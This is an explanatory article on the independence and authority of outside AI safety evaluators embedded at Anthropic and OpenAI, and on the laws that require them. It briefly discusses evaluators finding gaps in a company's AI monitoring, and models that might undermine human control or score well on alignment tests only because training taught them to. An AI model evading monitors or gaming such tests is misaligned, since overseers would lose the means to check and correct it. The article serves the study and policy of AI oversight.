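Strict rules on friendship and past employment would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether safety methods will still work on more capable models may take the expertise of a senior researcher in the field. Many of these researchers work for AI companies or used to. Waiting periods before people can move between evaluators and developers would help, but they would shrink an already small pool of experts.

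Evaluators need technical skills that match the system they assess. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, pointed out that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model could therefore underestimate the agent. Solaiman added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, so two competent evaluators may disagree only because they ran different tests.

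Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job. Six evaluators can't read everything that a large AI company's agents do in a day, so they have to read a sample or use AI agents to do the reading. The Hugging Face investigation shows that they can't yet rely on those agents without checking their work.

#### No power to stop anything

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their office arrangements are more alike than their authority. A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Evaluators can give advice and, within limits, publish it.

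Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This is an improvement on the Challenger launch, when the people with formal authority never heard the engineers' objections. But the committee belongs to the same organisation and may hear only about subjects within Transluce's narrow scope.

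Giving evaluators a veto would put them under more pressure, as it does other assessors. A smaller step would be to require a named executive to put any decision to overrule them in writing and send a copy to the board.

### Whether there is anything to audit against

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim and a settled way to check it. The companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it.

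Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so this criticism comes from inside the profession. It goes further than the carmakers' complaint about AV STEP, because carmakers know what a crash is and can count crashes, while nobody can estimate the frequency of AI takeovers from past cases.

Cotra proposes that evaluators work more like scientists than auditors. They should look for evidence on the important questions and publish as much of it as possible, so that other researchers can reach their own conclusions. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, and outside scientists could help write future standards. Publication would also show which evaluators are good and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

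This last benefit fills a gap in most rules on independence, because an organisation chart doesn't show whether an assessor's reasoning is sound. But the benefit depends on evidence that companies have reasons to withhold. METR's November report falls well short of what Cotra wants, as most of its most informative evidence was removed. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, and says that METR did not publish its code or its instructions to AI agents after the Hugging Face investigation.

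The lack of settled methods makes independence more important, because verdicts depend more on judgment. It also limits what an embedded evaluator can honestly conclude. A judgment such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" deserves less weight than a finding such as "Anthropic's monitor missed this traffic", because even honest experts may get the judgment wrong, while somebody else with access could check the finding.

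### Whether companies act on the findings

There is some evidence that outside reviews change what companies publish. After criticising Anthropic's February report, METR wrote a second review that anticipated changes to the public text, and said it expected Anthropic to make them. A better report is useful, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed how it trains or supervises its models.

The weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's monitoring are more promising, because a company can fix a faulty label quickly and the evaluator can repeat the attack to test the fix. According to Cotra, both companies have also reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents, so it is hard to know how much outside evaluators contributed to the decision.

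Neither example can show how often companies reject recommendations, but the follow-up reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would. If an evaluator made 20 recommendations and the company adopted 15, readers could check whether the other five were the expensive ones.

### What the law requires

Some laws on outside evaluation require a company to hire an assessor, while others only require it to disclose whether it did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires disclosure but not outside evaluation. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

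The European Union goes further for companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. But signing is voluntary, and a company could meet this requirement with tests of a nearly finished model, so the requirement doesn't by itself put an evaluator inside the company.

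Illinois combines the two approaches in SB 315 (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with these requirements. The company still chooses and presumably pays the auditor. Because the company also writes the framework, an auditor could confirm that the company published and followed it without deciding whether following it made the models safe.
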